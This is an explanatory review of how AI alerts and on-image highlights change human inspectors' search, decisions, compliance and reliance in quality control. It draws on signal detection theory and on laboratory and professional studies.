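# How AI cues change human visual inspection and reliance on automated alerts in quality control

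## What inspectors do and what the AI shows them

Visual inspection means examining an object, or an image of it, to decide whether it may pass. Factory workers inspect castings, aircraft parts and food. Airport screeners inspect X-rays of bags, and radiologists inspect mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In many of these workplaces, an AI system now also examines the image. It reports whether there may be a fault and often marks where, but a person makes the final decision. Both the person and the system make errors, and the hope is that each will catch some of the other's. But a mark on an image can change where people look and when they stop looking, so the pair may do worse on some items than the person would alone.

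### Search and decision

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Smart Quality Inspection for Manufacturing* repeats Sinclair's four-step account of inspection: someone presents the item, searches it for possible flaws, decides whether a flaw falls outside the specification, and accepts or rejects the item. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, See, Drury and colleagues identify search and decision as the two most complex steps, and Drury's mathematical model of inspection combines them.

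In its simplest form, the model multiplies the probability that an inspector's search lands on a fault (*s*) by the probability that the inspector then judges it correctly (*d*). The (*s* × *d*) product is the hit rate, the share of faulty items that the inspector detects. To reject a sound item, the inspector must notice something suspicious on it and then misjudge it. See and colleagues report that across 11 data sets, the model's predictions correlated with the observed hits and false alarms at above 0.8 in all but one case.

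Search and decision can fail independently, as the US Federal Aviation Administration found in its *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996). Researchers filmed twelve experienced airline inspectors looking for cracks growing out from under rivet heads. When an inspector paused at a rivet and moved the flashlight or their head for a better view, the researchers assumed the search had found something. They counted whatever the inspector did next as the decision. The eleven inspectors with usable film located only 44 to 69% of the cracks, and their decisions varied much more. Inspector 5 located 48% of the cracks and reported all of them. Inspector 2 located 49% but dismissed more than half of those, and so reported only 20% of all the cracks. Inspector 6 reported every rivet they paused to examine, including sound ones. Some of this variation is probably due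 to differences in criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before calling something a fault.

A pause is a crude sign, though. Someone whose eyes cross a crack without registering it does not pause, and on film that looks like a failure of search. Eye tracking can separate the two cases. Aust, Mitrovic and Pons (2021), in *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection of Aircraft*, recorded the gaze of 50 staff at an engine workshop as they examined photographs of compressor blades, and distinguished three ways to miss a defect:

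- In a search error the eyes never land on the defect.
- In a recognition error they land on it too briefly for the person to take it in. Researchers commonly set the threshold somewhere between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds.
- In a decision error the person looks long enough and wrongly judges the defect acceptable.

On one dirty blade with two defects, an inspector, an engineer and an assembly operator all missed both. The inspector never looked at the first defect, and studied the second for some time but accepted it. The other two looked at both defects only briefly. A long look can also mean that someone is struggling to interpret what they see, so Aust and colleagues checked the gaze data by having participants mark each defect they found.

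Inspectors can also stop searching too early, after finding one defect. In the FAA experiment, all twelve inspectors reported an aircraft frame that had broken in two, but only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches above the break. One inspector moved on, saying the whole frame would need repair anyway. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search". Stopping is sensible enough if one defect is enough to reject the part, but it is harmful when the repair depends on knowing about the others.

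Expectations also affect where inspectors look. Inspectors in the FAA experiment who expected a crack in a particular place examined that place thoroughly and sometimes neglected flaws right next to it. None of them had an AI system, but a box drawn on an image creates a very similar expectation. Being shown the location of a flaw did not always help. One job card, the instruction sheet for the task, showed the exact site of a real but partly hidden crack, and seven of the twelve inspectors still missed it.

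### How often unaided inspectors err

See, Drury and colleagues give 20 to 30% as the typical error rate for most inspection tasks, a figure they take from Drury and Fox in 1975. Their minimum, one error in a thousand, applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. See (2014), in *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, arrived at the same 20 to 30% in a review of research since the 1950s for Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. The review also found that inspectors pass faulty items more often than they reject sound ones, and that no defect is one that all inspectors detect. (The broken frame in the FAA's test aircraft is a counterexample, but then it was a frame in two pieces.)

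An "error rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which errors it counts. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports a study in which 82 working inspectors examined 140 parts of a kind used in nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly better than the 80% that See gives as the industry average. They also rejected 35% of the acceptable ones, an unusually high scrap rate. Aust and colleagues list precision parts for nuclear weapons at an "accuracy" of 75%, which is the average of the 85% of defective parts rejected and the 65% of acceptable parts passed. If that is where their number comes from, it hides the fact that the inspectors made errors more often on acceptable parts than on defective ones.

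The figures in their list of earlier studies range from 42% for aircraft cargo bays to 76% for acoustic tiles, with highway bridges at 52% and piston rings at 67%. In their own experiment, people judged 86.8% of clean blades and 66.8% of dirty ones correctly. Trained inspectors were faster than the engineers and assembly operators but no more accurate. For machined products, *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* puts the share of defective items that people identify at 50 to 80%, and reaching the upper end requires considerable training. So 20 to 30% is a reasonable middle value for human error, but the rate for any particular job can be far from it.

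See and colleagues describe search as the part of inspection least likely to reach a high level of success, which is the argument for a machine that shows inspectors where to look. See and colleagues also warn that once a machine takes over some or all of the search, any weakness in the inspector's decisions becomes more prominent.

### What the AI shows

*A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of labour, based on two years of work with manufacturers and technology providers. The production line supplies an image or another kind of sample, and a machine-learning model labels it with a score, a yes or no, or a category such as a type of defect. When the system raises an alert, or when a person chooses to call up a sample, that person confirms or overrides the label.

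Under that arrangement, nobody has to look at items the AI has passed, so a person may never see a fault the AI missed. In a second arrangement, the person views every image and the AI only advises. Most of the research on cues concerns this second arrangement, because the person can correct missed faults as well as false alerts only when they see every image.

The advice can be an indirect cue, which indicates whether the AI has detected a possible fault but not where, or a direct cue, which marks the suspected place on the image. The two help with different parts of the job. An inspector who sees only the word "faulty" above an image must still search all of it, unless they accept the AI's result without checking. A mark lets them go straight to one spot and judge what is there.

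Direct cues also vary. A bounding box is a plain rectangle around the suspected area, and it keeps the same size and shape whatever the type of fault. A heatmap colours the image according to how much each region contributed to the AI's classification, but the colour can cover the defect that the person needs to examine. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, chose boxes for this reason, while noting that heatmaps are more common.

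### Five outcomes on one tray

For example, Müller and colleagues simulated a chocolate factory. Each mould, or tray, holds 81 chocolate bars in three rows and is faulty if one bar has a small defect, such as an air bubble, a hair or a scratch. Before the tray appears, a message shows whether the AI has classified it as faulty or okay. If the AI has classified it as faulty, a red box then marks the suspected place. This gives five possible cases.

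| Outcome | The tray | AI's message | Red box | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | One faulty bar | Faulty | On the faulty bar | Reject |
| Correct rejection | All bars sound | Okay | None | Pass |
| AI miss | One faulty bar | Okay | None | Reject |
| AI false alarm | All bars sound | Faulty | On a sound bar | Pass |
| Misplaced highlight | One faulty bar | Faulty | On a sound bar | Reject |

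Some of the five cases look the same to the person at first. A correct rejection and an AI miss both show a reassuring message and no box. An AI false alarm and a misplaced highlight both show a warning and a box around a good bar. The person can tell the cases in each pair apart only by searching the bars that are not highlighted, which the cue seems to make unnecessary. If the AI gives only the message, a misplaced highlight cannot occur. The case is then an ordinary correct detection, because the person reads "faulty" and the tray is faulty.

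A system can be right about the tray and wrong about the bar because it often uses two separate programs. The first, the classifier, takes in the whole image and returns a verdict. The second, an explanation method, estimates which parts of the image led to that verdict. Some methods trace the classifier's score back through the network, while others cover patches of the image one at a time and record how far the score falls. Müller and colleagues point out that different methods applied to the same classifier can produce strikingly different pictures. So a classifier may respond to a real hair on a bar in the top row while the explanation method assigns the greatest weight to a patch in the bottom row. The message is then correct, but the box appears in the wrong row.

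The same display can also appear if the classifier responded to a harmless reflection on a tray that happened to contain a fault elsewhere. The explanation is then accurate, and the classifier was correct only by luck. An inspector could not tell the two cases apart, but an engineer would need to, since this one calls for a better classifier and the other for a better explanation method.

Müller and colleagues use "miss" and "false alarm" only for the AI's errors. A person makes an omission error by passing a faulty item and a commission error by rejecting a sound one. These errors often come from trusting the AI when it is wrong. Trusting a miss leads to an omission error, and trusting a false alarm leads to a commission error. But people can also make an omission error by distrusting the AI when it correctly flags a faulty tray but highlights a sound bar. Someone who checks the highlighted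 bar may conclude that the AI was mistaken and pass the tray, while someone who rejects the tray without looking gets it right. The number of correct answers is therefore a poor measure of how carefully people looked.

It is also hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of inspected items that are faulty. If 20 of 1,000 trays are faulty, the base rate is 2%. An inspector with a hit rate of 80% rejects 16 of the faulty trays and makes four omission errors. An inspector who passes all 1,000 trays without looking is right 98% of the time but has a hit rate of zero.

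### What different kinds of study can show

Alarm experiments test only the decision part of the job. Participants respond to a warning or its absence, and the researcher sets how often the warning is wrong. Laboratory search tasks also require participants to look for a target, usually in simple or artificial images over many trials, so they can show whether a mark makes people overlook a target elsewhere. Simulated inspection uses images closer to those of a real job. With eye tracking, it can also show whether a person who passed a faulty tray ever looked at the fault.

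Experiments with professionals test whether skill and habit alter these effects, but they have two recurrent weaknesses. First, their test sets contain far more faults than ordinary work does. Eight of the twelve blades that Aust and colleagues used were defective, which they acknowledge may have affected what people expected to find. Second, few professionals are available, and they differ a great deal from one another. The FAA researchers calculated how this would affect a comparison between two groups of twelve inspectors, using the crack length that each inspector detects nine times in ten. The second group's median would have to be 27% shorter or 37% longer than the first group's for the difference to be statistically significant. Smaller effects could still matter on an aircraft but would go unnoticed. Having each person work both with and without the cue helps, because people then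 serve as their own comparison.

Observing a system in use captures the real base rate, time pressure and consequences, but often doesn't reveal whether the items people passed were defective. As Oppermann and colleagues note, quality problems often emerge later in production or after it, and some omission errors presumably never come to light. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes a partial remedy used at airports, where software projects fictional threats onto the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. This gives a detection rate for the fictional threats under working conditions.

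Many experiments use no working AI. To compare the five outcomes, a researcher needs enough trays of each kind, and matching trays with and without the box. A real classifier might make hundreds of errors of one kind and none of another, so Müller and colleagues wrote the AI's verdicts themselves and placed the boxes by hand. This let them control the type of error but made the task somewhat less realistic. Real systems probably err most on difficult images, such as those with glare or a very faint scratch, and people are likely to have trouble with some of the same images. If a researcher spreads the AI's errors evenly over easy and hard items, that overlap disappears, and human checking may look more effective than it would be on a production line.

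## What detection theory predicts, and alarm experiments that tested it

An inspector who reads "faulty" above a tray has two sources of evidence, the message and what they can see. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty dating from the 1940s, gives a rule for combining them. It covers only the decision part of inspection, the *d* in Drury's model, which comes after the inspector has looked. In most experiments that tested the theory, participants judged the length of a rectangle or read a gauge while a light or voice warned them.

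### Discriminability and criterion

Detection theory represents an inspector's impression of a part as a single score, which is higher the more the part looks faulty. Faulty parts score higher on average, but the scores of sound and faulty parts form two overlapping bell curves, so a middling score could come from either. Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the cut-off above which the inspector says "faulty".

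With a d' of 1 and a cut-off halfway between the peaks, an inspector rejects 69% of faulty parts and 31% of sound ones. With a d' of 2.3 and the same kind of cut-off, the figures are 87% and 13%. If the first inspector moves the cut-off up by half a standard deviation, they reject only 16% of sound parts but also only 50% of faulty ones. They now demand more evidence, but they are no better at telling the parts apart. That is why a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound parts that the observer calls faulty. The two together give

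d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations.

The inspectors of weapon parts in See's study had a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 35%, which means that as a group they had a d' of about 1.4 and a low criterion. With the same d' and a cut-off halfway between the peaks, they would have rejected about 76% of the defective parts and 24% of the acceptable ones, so their high hit rate came partly from a readiness to reject parts.

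### How an alert should change the criterion

The best criterion is easier to work out if we express it as how many times more likely a faulty part is than a sound one to produce the evidence at the cut-off. This ratio is 1 halfway between the peaks.

Passing a part risks an omission error, and rejecting it risks a commission error. Rejection is the cheaper choice once the probability that the part is faulty, times the cost of an omission error, exceeds the probability that it is sound, times the cost of a commission error. By Bayes' theorem, what the inspector sees multiplies the prior odds that the part is faulty by the ratio just described. Rearranging gives

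best criterion = (probability sound ÷ probability faulty) × (cost of a commission error ÷ cost of an omission error).

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) applies this rule to a person who also receives a yes-or-no warning. The warning changes the odds but not the costs. The inspector should use the odds among flagged parts after an alert, and the odds among unflagged parts when there is no alert.

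In a batch of 10,000 parts of which 1% are faulty, an AI that detects 90% of the faulty parts and flags 5% of the sound ones would raise 585 alerts, 90 on faulty parts and 495 on sound ones. The positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged part is faulty, is 15.4%. Of the 9,415 unflagged parts, 10 are faulty, so the negative predictive value, the probability that an unflagged part is sound, is 99.9%. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the inspector's best criterion equals the ratio of sound to faulty parts, which is 99 without the AI (9,900 to 100), 5.5 for flagged parts (495 to 90) and 940.5 for unflagged parts (9,405 to 10).

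Although more than four in five of these alerts are false, an inspector should need only one-eighteenth as much evidence to reject a flagged part as they would without the alert. They should still examine the part, because rejecting every flagged part without looking would scrap 495 sound parts to stop 90 faulty ones.

If both errors cost the same, an unaided inspector with a d' of 2 who followed the rule would catch only 10 of the 100 faulty parts, because lowering the criterion would add more scrapped sound parts than caught faults. With the AI, the same inspector would catch 50. Few factories would be happy with either result, because they do not value the two errors equally. If an omission error costs 99 times as much as a commission error, the three criteria fall to 1, 0.06 and 9.5. The inspector alone would then catch 84 faults and scrap about 1,570 sound parts. With the AI, they would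 catch 94 and scrap about 490.

The same AI calls for very different behaviour in a laboratory if two thirds of the items are faulty, as eight of the twelve blades were in Aust and colleagues' experiment. Out of 3,000 items, the AI would flag 1,800 faulty ones and only 50 sound ones, and would leave 950 sound ones and 200 faulty ones unflagged.

| | 1% of items faulty | Two thirds of items faulty |
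|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 15.4% | 97.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 82.6% |
| Best criterion without the AI | 99 | 0.5 |
| Best criterion after an alert | 5.5 | 0.03 |
| Best criterion after silence | 940.5 | 4.75 |

The criteria assume equal costs. At the low base rate, alerts are usually wrong, and items that raise no alert are almost always sound. At the high base rate, alerts are almost always right, but about one in six items that raise no alert is faulty. Participants who learn to accept alerts and double-check the remaining items are therefore using a strategy that suits the high base rate in the laboratory but is close to the wrong one for the low base rate in a factory. Researchers cannot call someone's behaviour over-reliance without knowing the base rate that person was working with.

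All of this assumes that the person and the AI err independently. The faulty parts that the AI misses must be no harder for the inspector to catch than other faulty parts, and the sound parts that it wrongly flags must be no more likely to look faulty to the inspector than other sound parts. A very faint scratch violates this assumption because both may miss it. An inspector who finds nothing on an unflagged part then has less reason to be confident that the part is sound than the calculation implies. Meyer and Kuchar make the same assumption and expect the real benefits of a warning to be smaller than the ones they calculate.

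Those benefits are modest to begin with. Meyer and Kuchar computed the highest d' that a person and a yes-or-no aid can reach together, and found that it comes close to

√(d'<sub>person</sub>² + d'<sub>aid</sub>² − 0.3 × d'<sub>person</sub> × d'<sub>aid</sub>).

If the person and the aid each have a d' of 1 alone, the pair can reach about 1.3. A person with 1 and an aid with 0.5 can reach 1.08, and a person with 1 and an aid with 2 can reach 2.06, so in both cases the weaker member adds almost nothing. Mistakes in weighting also hurt most in these unequal pairs. Someone who trusts a poor aid too much, or a very good aid too little, can easily make the pair perform worse than its better member alone.

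### People move the criterion too little

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the rule in a simulated quality control task. Sixty students judged rectangles of varying height. Defective items were taller on average, and a red or green light showed whether a classification system had classed the item as defective or intact. The heights of defective and intact items overlapped more for half of the students, who had a d' of 1, than for the other half, who had a d' of 2.3. Each student worked with two systems, one with a d' of 1 and one with 2.3. Defects made up 40% of the items. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one, so the best criterion without the light was 1.

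With the better system, 82% of red lights and 91% of green lights were correct. Students who found the rectangles hard to judge should have used two cut-offs 3.9 standard deviations apart, one for each colour of light, but theirs were only 2.0 apart. Their combined d' was 2.0, while the light alone had a d' of 2.3, so they would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles. Students who could judge the rectangles well moved their cut-offs by the right amount with the poorer system but too little with the better one.

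Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the Greek letter for the criterion. Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from industrial inspection, dental X-rays and military target detection, going back to the 1960s. They summarize the experiments as showing that people give good aids too little weight and worthless aids too much. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reports an example of people giving a worthless aid too much weight. Students controlled a simulated production process with a warning indicator, which in some conditions was unrelated to the state of the process. They kept responding to it until the end of the experiment, and found it particularly hard to ignore when it was part of the display they were judging. A box drawn on an image of the product is also part of the display being judged, though Meyer's experiment did not include one.

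People also make poor use of better aids. McCarley (2020) gave participants an aid with a d' of 3 that also reported how certain it was. Their performance came close to that of the least efficient mathematical model in the comparison, and they used the aid much less effectively than people working in pairs used each other's judgments.

Most of these participants relied too little on good aids, which doesn't quite fit the common worry about over-reliance. But they could take in a rectangle at a glance, so they had little reason to accept the light's signal without checking. A 1977 experiment by Murrell, which Meyer and Kuchar describe, was closer to inspection. Participants looked for one longer line among sixteen, arranged in four groups. A cue that a long line was present helped them only when it also indicated which group to look in.

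### Compliance and reliance

In the 2001 paper, Meyer also suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) treats them as two forms of response. Compliance means acting as if there is a fault when the AI raises an alert, and reliance means acting as if there is none when it does not. An inspector can show a lot of one and little of the other.

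For fixed costs, the rule for the best criterion predicts that compliance after an alert should rise and fall only with the positive predictive value, and reliance after silence only with the negative predictive value. If the AI in the example flagged 10% of sound parts instead of 5%, the positive predictive value would fall from 15.4% to 8.3%. The unflagged parts would still contain 10 faults, but among 8,920 parts instead of 9,415. A rational inspector would therefore comply less and rely on the AI's silence almost exactly as before. If the AI instead missed 20 faults rather than 10, the risk in an unflagged part would double, while the positive predictive value would fall only to 13.9%, so reliance should fall and compliance should barely change.

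Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published in a journal in 2007). The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They pressed a key when the gauge's value left the permitted range, a failure that occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and a second heard a perfectly accurate spoken alert. The third group's alert caught every failure but added 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alerts were 60% accurate, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

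The students with the miss-prone alert behaved much as the theory predicts. When the alert sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, as fast as students with the perfect alert. When it was silent, they watched the gauge and caught 95% of the failures it missed, but watching the gauge made their steering worse.

False alarms also seemed to make students rely less on the alert's silence, which the theory does not predict. Students who heard false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, which is the expected loss of compliance. But their alert never missed a failure, so they should have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice alert. Apparently they watched it anyway, because their average steering error before any alert was 243, compared with 182 in the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alert or none. The difference between the two imperfect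 alerts was not statistically significant. Despite the extra watching, their d' for gauge failures was only 2.04, compared with 2.61 with the miss-prone alert and 3.03 with no aid.

Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. Frequent alerts may disrupt steering by grabbing attention. False alarms may damage trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses. Or people may look at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. Looking early would be fairly sensible, since this group heard an alert in 72 of 80 trials and had to check nearly every one. But Dixon and colleagues doubt this third explanation, because people who had prepared should have responded faster, and these students responded more slowly.

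*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reports an experiment that avoided two peculiarities of the earlier one. Neither alerts nor all-clears were ever perfectly reliable, and false alarms were no easier to notice than misses. Sixty students saw blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and reported whether a 3 was present, as it was half the time. Two seconds before each grid, except in blocks without cues, they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". After each answer, they learned whether they had been right. The researchers measured compliance as the drop in a student's criterion after a red cue, and reliance as the rise after a green one, both compared with the blocks without cues.

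Two groups of students had cues with the same positive predictive value, 90%, but negative predictive values of 75% and 95%. As predicted, their compliance did not differ significantly. The other two groups had cues with the same negative predictive value, 90%, but positive predictive values of 75% and 95%. Their reliance should not have differed, but it did. Students in the group where 25% of the red cues were wrong did not measurably rely on the green cues, although 90% of the green cues were right. All four groups had a lower d' than they would have had by copying the cue.

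This weakens the explanation that false alarms matter more because they are more noticeable. But with only 15 students in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect of misses on compliance. It also reported only these crossed effects, so it does not show how strongly each response followed its own predictive value.

Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear omission errors more than commission errors, and therefore stop relying on silence whenever anything reduces their trust. If so, the scoring did not create that fear, because participants lost ten points for either error. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that the danger an error posed had a pronounced effect on how people rated the AI, which fits this idea, at least for opinions. What people do after an alert may still differ from how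 they rate the AI.

The most recent behavioural evidence supports Meyer's original prediction. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, Schuler (2024) pooled earlier studies and found that people more often complied without checking as the positive predictive value rose (regression coefficient 0.74), and more often relied without checking as the negative predictive value rose (0.89). They checked more often when the automation was worse. In Schuler's own experiments, participants steered while looking for threats in images, and learned after each trial how they had done. They adapted their responses to alerts and to silence independently, with no sign of the spillover earlier experiments had found.

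Schuler recorded whether people checked the images, while Wiczorek and colleagues inferred a criterion from people's answers, so the two measures may not agree. It seems safe to say that false alarms reduce compliance and that AI misses reduce reliance. Whether false alarms also reduce reliance probably depends on the task.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms respond late to a true one, or not at all. Some of this is rational, because an alert deserves less weight as its positive predictive value falls, and an inspector who checks before acting is doing the job properly. This distrust becomes a problem when inspectors check too late or never check.

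Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye tracking to see where the delay arises. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures. When an alert sounded while they were examining a target, pilots with a perfect alert first looked at the gauges after 4.5 seconds, those with a miss-prone alert after 4.0 seconds, and those with an alert prone to false alarms after 16 seconds. The false-alarm group then examined the gauges for about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alert group before responding.

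Under this high workload, pilots detected 92% of the failures without any aid, 58% with the miss-prone alert, and 42% with the false-alarm-prone alert. The false-alarm-prone system produced only three false alarms per pilot, very few for so large an effect. But Wickens and colleagues had told the pilots what kind of error to expect, so this warning may have contributed as much to the delay as experience did.

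The gaze data also bear on spillover. During quieter periods, pilots with no alert spent 13.0% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 5.7% for pilots with the perfect alert and 18.6% for those with the miss-prone alert. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert spent 11.3%, so it saved them hardly any monitoring even though it missed only one failure in ten.

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses because they damage both compliance and reliance. Wickens, one of those colleagues, soon published evidence against this conclusion with Colcombe in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. They ran two experiments, each with twelve student pilots who steered while watching a display of nearby aircraft for possible collisions. The alert produced ten misses and ten false alarms in the first experiment,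 and four misses and sixteen false alarms in the second, which used a lower alert threshold.

The pilots' d' was higher with the second alert (3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first experiment), and they steered better too. They responded about a second more slowly under some conditions, which is a mild cry-wolf effect, but there was no overall difference in speed. The second alert was only slightly more discriminating than the first (a d' of 1.54 against 1.33). Wickens and Colcombe say they cannot fully explain such a large improvement, and some of it may reflect differences between the pilots, since each experiment used a different group.

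The share of alerts that were true helps reconcile the two results. It was about 70% in the second Wickens and Colcombe experiment and 56% in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, where four out of five normal trials set off the voice. Lowering an AI's threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and the first few added false alarms may well be worth accepting. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to rare events, where most alerts can be false. In the example with 1% faulty parts, only 15% of alerts are true, a much smaller share than in any of these experiments.

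The harm from false alarms also depends on how much effort it takes to check them. A pilot must stop looking at something else and read a difficult gauge, whereas an inspector whose AI draws a box around one chocolate bar only has to look at that bar. This is probably why false alarms proved harmless in Müller and colleagues' simulated factory.

### The 70 percent estimate

The figure designers most often see for how accurate an aid must be to be worth having is 70%, from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how they derived it. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people worked with an imperfect aid and without one. They scored a comparison 1 if the aid had helped significantly, −1 if it had done significant harm, and 0 otherwise, with a few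 scores of 2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of accuracy. The straight line they fitted to these scores crossed zero where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 63 to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules about which comparisons to include, and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated a crossing point of 65%, close to the original, but with a confidence interval of 39 to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies had found any harm. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, and one was the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without those two studies, the data contain no crossing point.

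Percentage correct is also a poor measure of an AI when faults are rare, as it is of an inspector. The AI in the example scores about 95%, but one that never raised an alert would score 99%. Rein and colleagues had this problem when they assessed software that warns air traffic controllers of possible collisions. The software comfortably passed the 65% mark if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and failed if they counted none.

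Several studies in Rein and colleagues' collection show that a single threshold reveals little about whether an aid helps. In a baggage-screening task, volunteers did better with an aid that was right 78% of the time, even though more than half of its alerts were false. In another task, an aid that was right 95% of the time but detected only 40% of the targets helped moderately. Across all the studies, Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between an aid's benefit and either its hit rate or its positive predictive value.

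Detection theory gives no reason to expect a universal threshold. An aid that is right on 70% of faulty items and 70% of sound ones has a d' of about 1.05. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, it could raise a person's d' from 0.5 to about 1.1. A person with a d' of 2 could reach about 2.1 at best, and would lose that gain by trusting the aid even slightly too much.

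## Laboratory search experiments with highlighted targets

Detection theory doesn't cover how long an inspector keeps looking, which matters most when the AI has marked the wrong place or nothing. Psychologists study search time with tasks in which a participant looks for a target, such as a letter T, among similar items and reports whether it is there. The target represents the fault, and a circle or box around one item serves as a direct cue.

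### Deciding to stop

People can stop searching when they find the target, but if they don't find it, they must decide when to give up. That decision is easy if the target would be conspicuous. For example, people can report almost immediately that there is no orange item among red and green ones, however many there are. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* summarizes the reasoning as "I would have found it".

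In a harder search, people can't reliably stop after checking every item once, because they remember poorly where they have looked. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* cites evidence that they often return to the same items several times before finding a simple target. Many models of search therefore assume a quitting threshold, an amount of searching after which a person who has found nothing answers "absent". *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* explains that choosing when to stop means weighing the time saved against the risk of missing the target.

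In a laboratory, feedback about missed targets lets people adjust this threshold. Real searchers often get no such feedback and may know only about the targets they find. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, suggested that people then set the threshold by how long their successful searches take. To test this, they tracked participants' eyes and, at a chosen moment, secretly introduced a target near where the person was looking. The average time to find a target affected how long people searched before answering "absent", but the variability of those times did not. If the same holds for inspectors, an AI that quickly directs them to most faults might also make them give up sooner on finding the rest.

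### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which participants looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% of the images did.

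Kunar and colleagues found the same pattern when 24 people searched for a T among Ls. Participants missed 15% of the Ts at a base rate of 50% and 32% at a base rate of 2%. These figures exclude slips of the finger, which participants could correct on the next trial. Including those slips, the miss rates were 19% and 40%.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop searching before they have examined enough of the image. When Ts were rare, participants took 2.3 seconds to answer "absent", compared with 2.9 seconds when Ts were common. In an earlier eye-tracking study that Kunar and colleagues cite, people had never looked at most of the rare targets they missed. But forcing people to wait before answering does not remove the effect, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. When targets are rare, people also need more evidence to answer "present"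 (a higher criterion), while their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d') stays about the same.

Neither change is necessarily a mistake. The best criterion rises as faults become rarer, and a long search of an item that is almost certainly sound is unlikely to find a fault. But the searcher's trade-off may not match the employer's. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, motivated participants missed fewer rare targets than others did. Their d' was no better, but they were more willing to say "present" and took longer to say "absent".

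The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in the test session. A test in which half the items are faulty may therefore overestimate an inspector's hit rate on the job.

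Kunar and colleagues cite a conflicting study from 2003, in which prevalence made little difference to how well readers detected a range of abnormalities. But that study measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which summarizes discriminability across all possible criteria. A reader who became more reluctant to report abnormalities would miss more of them without necessarily changing that area.

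Inspectors watching a conveyor belt may have no separate images to stop searching. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied people who continuously monitored a moving display. These participants also missed more targets when targets were rare, and early quitting cannot explain this because the task had no point at which to quit.

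### A mark in the wrong place

A conspicuous object can shorten a search even if it carries no information. Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, analysed the eye movements of 40 people looking for a vertical blue line among tilted ones. On half the trials, one of the tilted lines was red and four times as large. Participants missed 6.5% of the targets when the red line was present, compared with 4.2% when it was absent. On trials with no target, they answered slightly sooner and looked at about 6% less of the display when the red line was present.

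Participants seldom looked at the red line. Even on trials where they never looked at it, they missed 5.8% of the targets, so a mark can disrupt a search without drawing the eyes. Lawrence, Cochrane and colleagues (2023), in *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy*, found that instructions stressing accuracy or speed altered this kind of early quitting but did not eliminate it.

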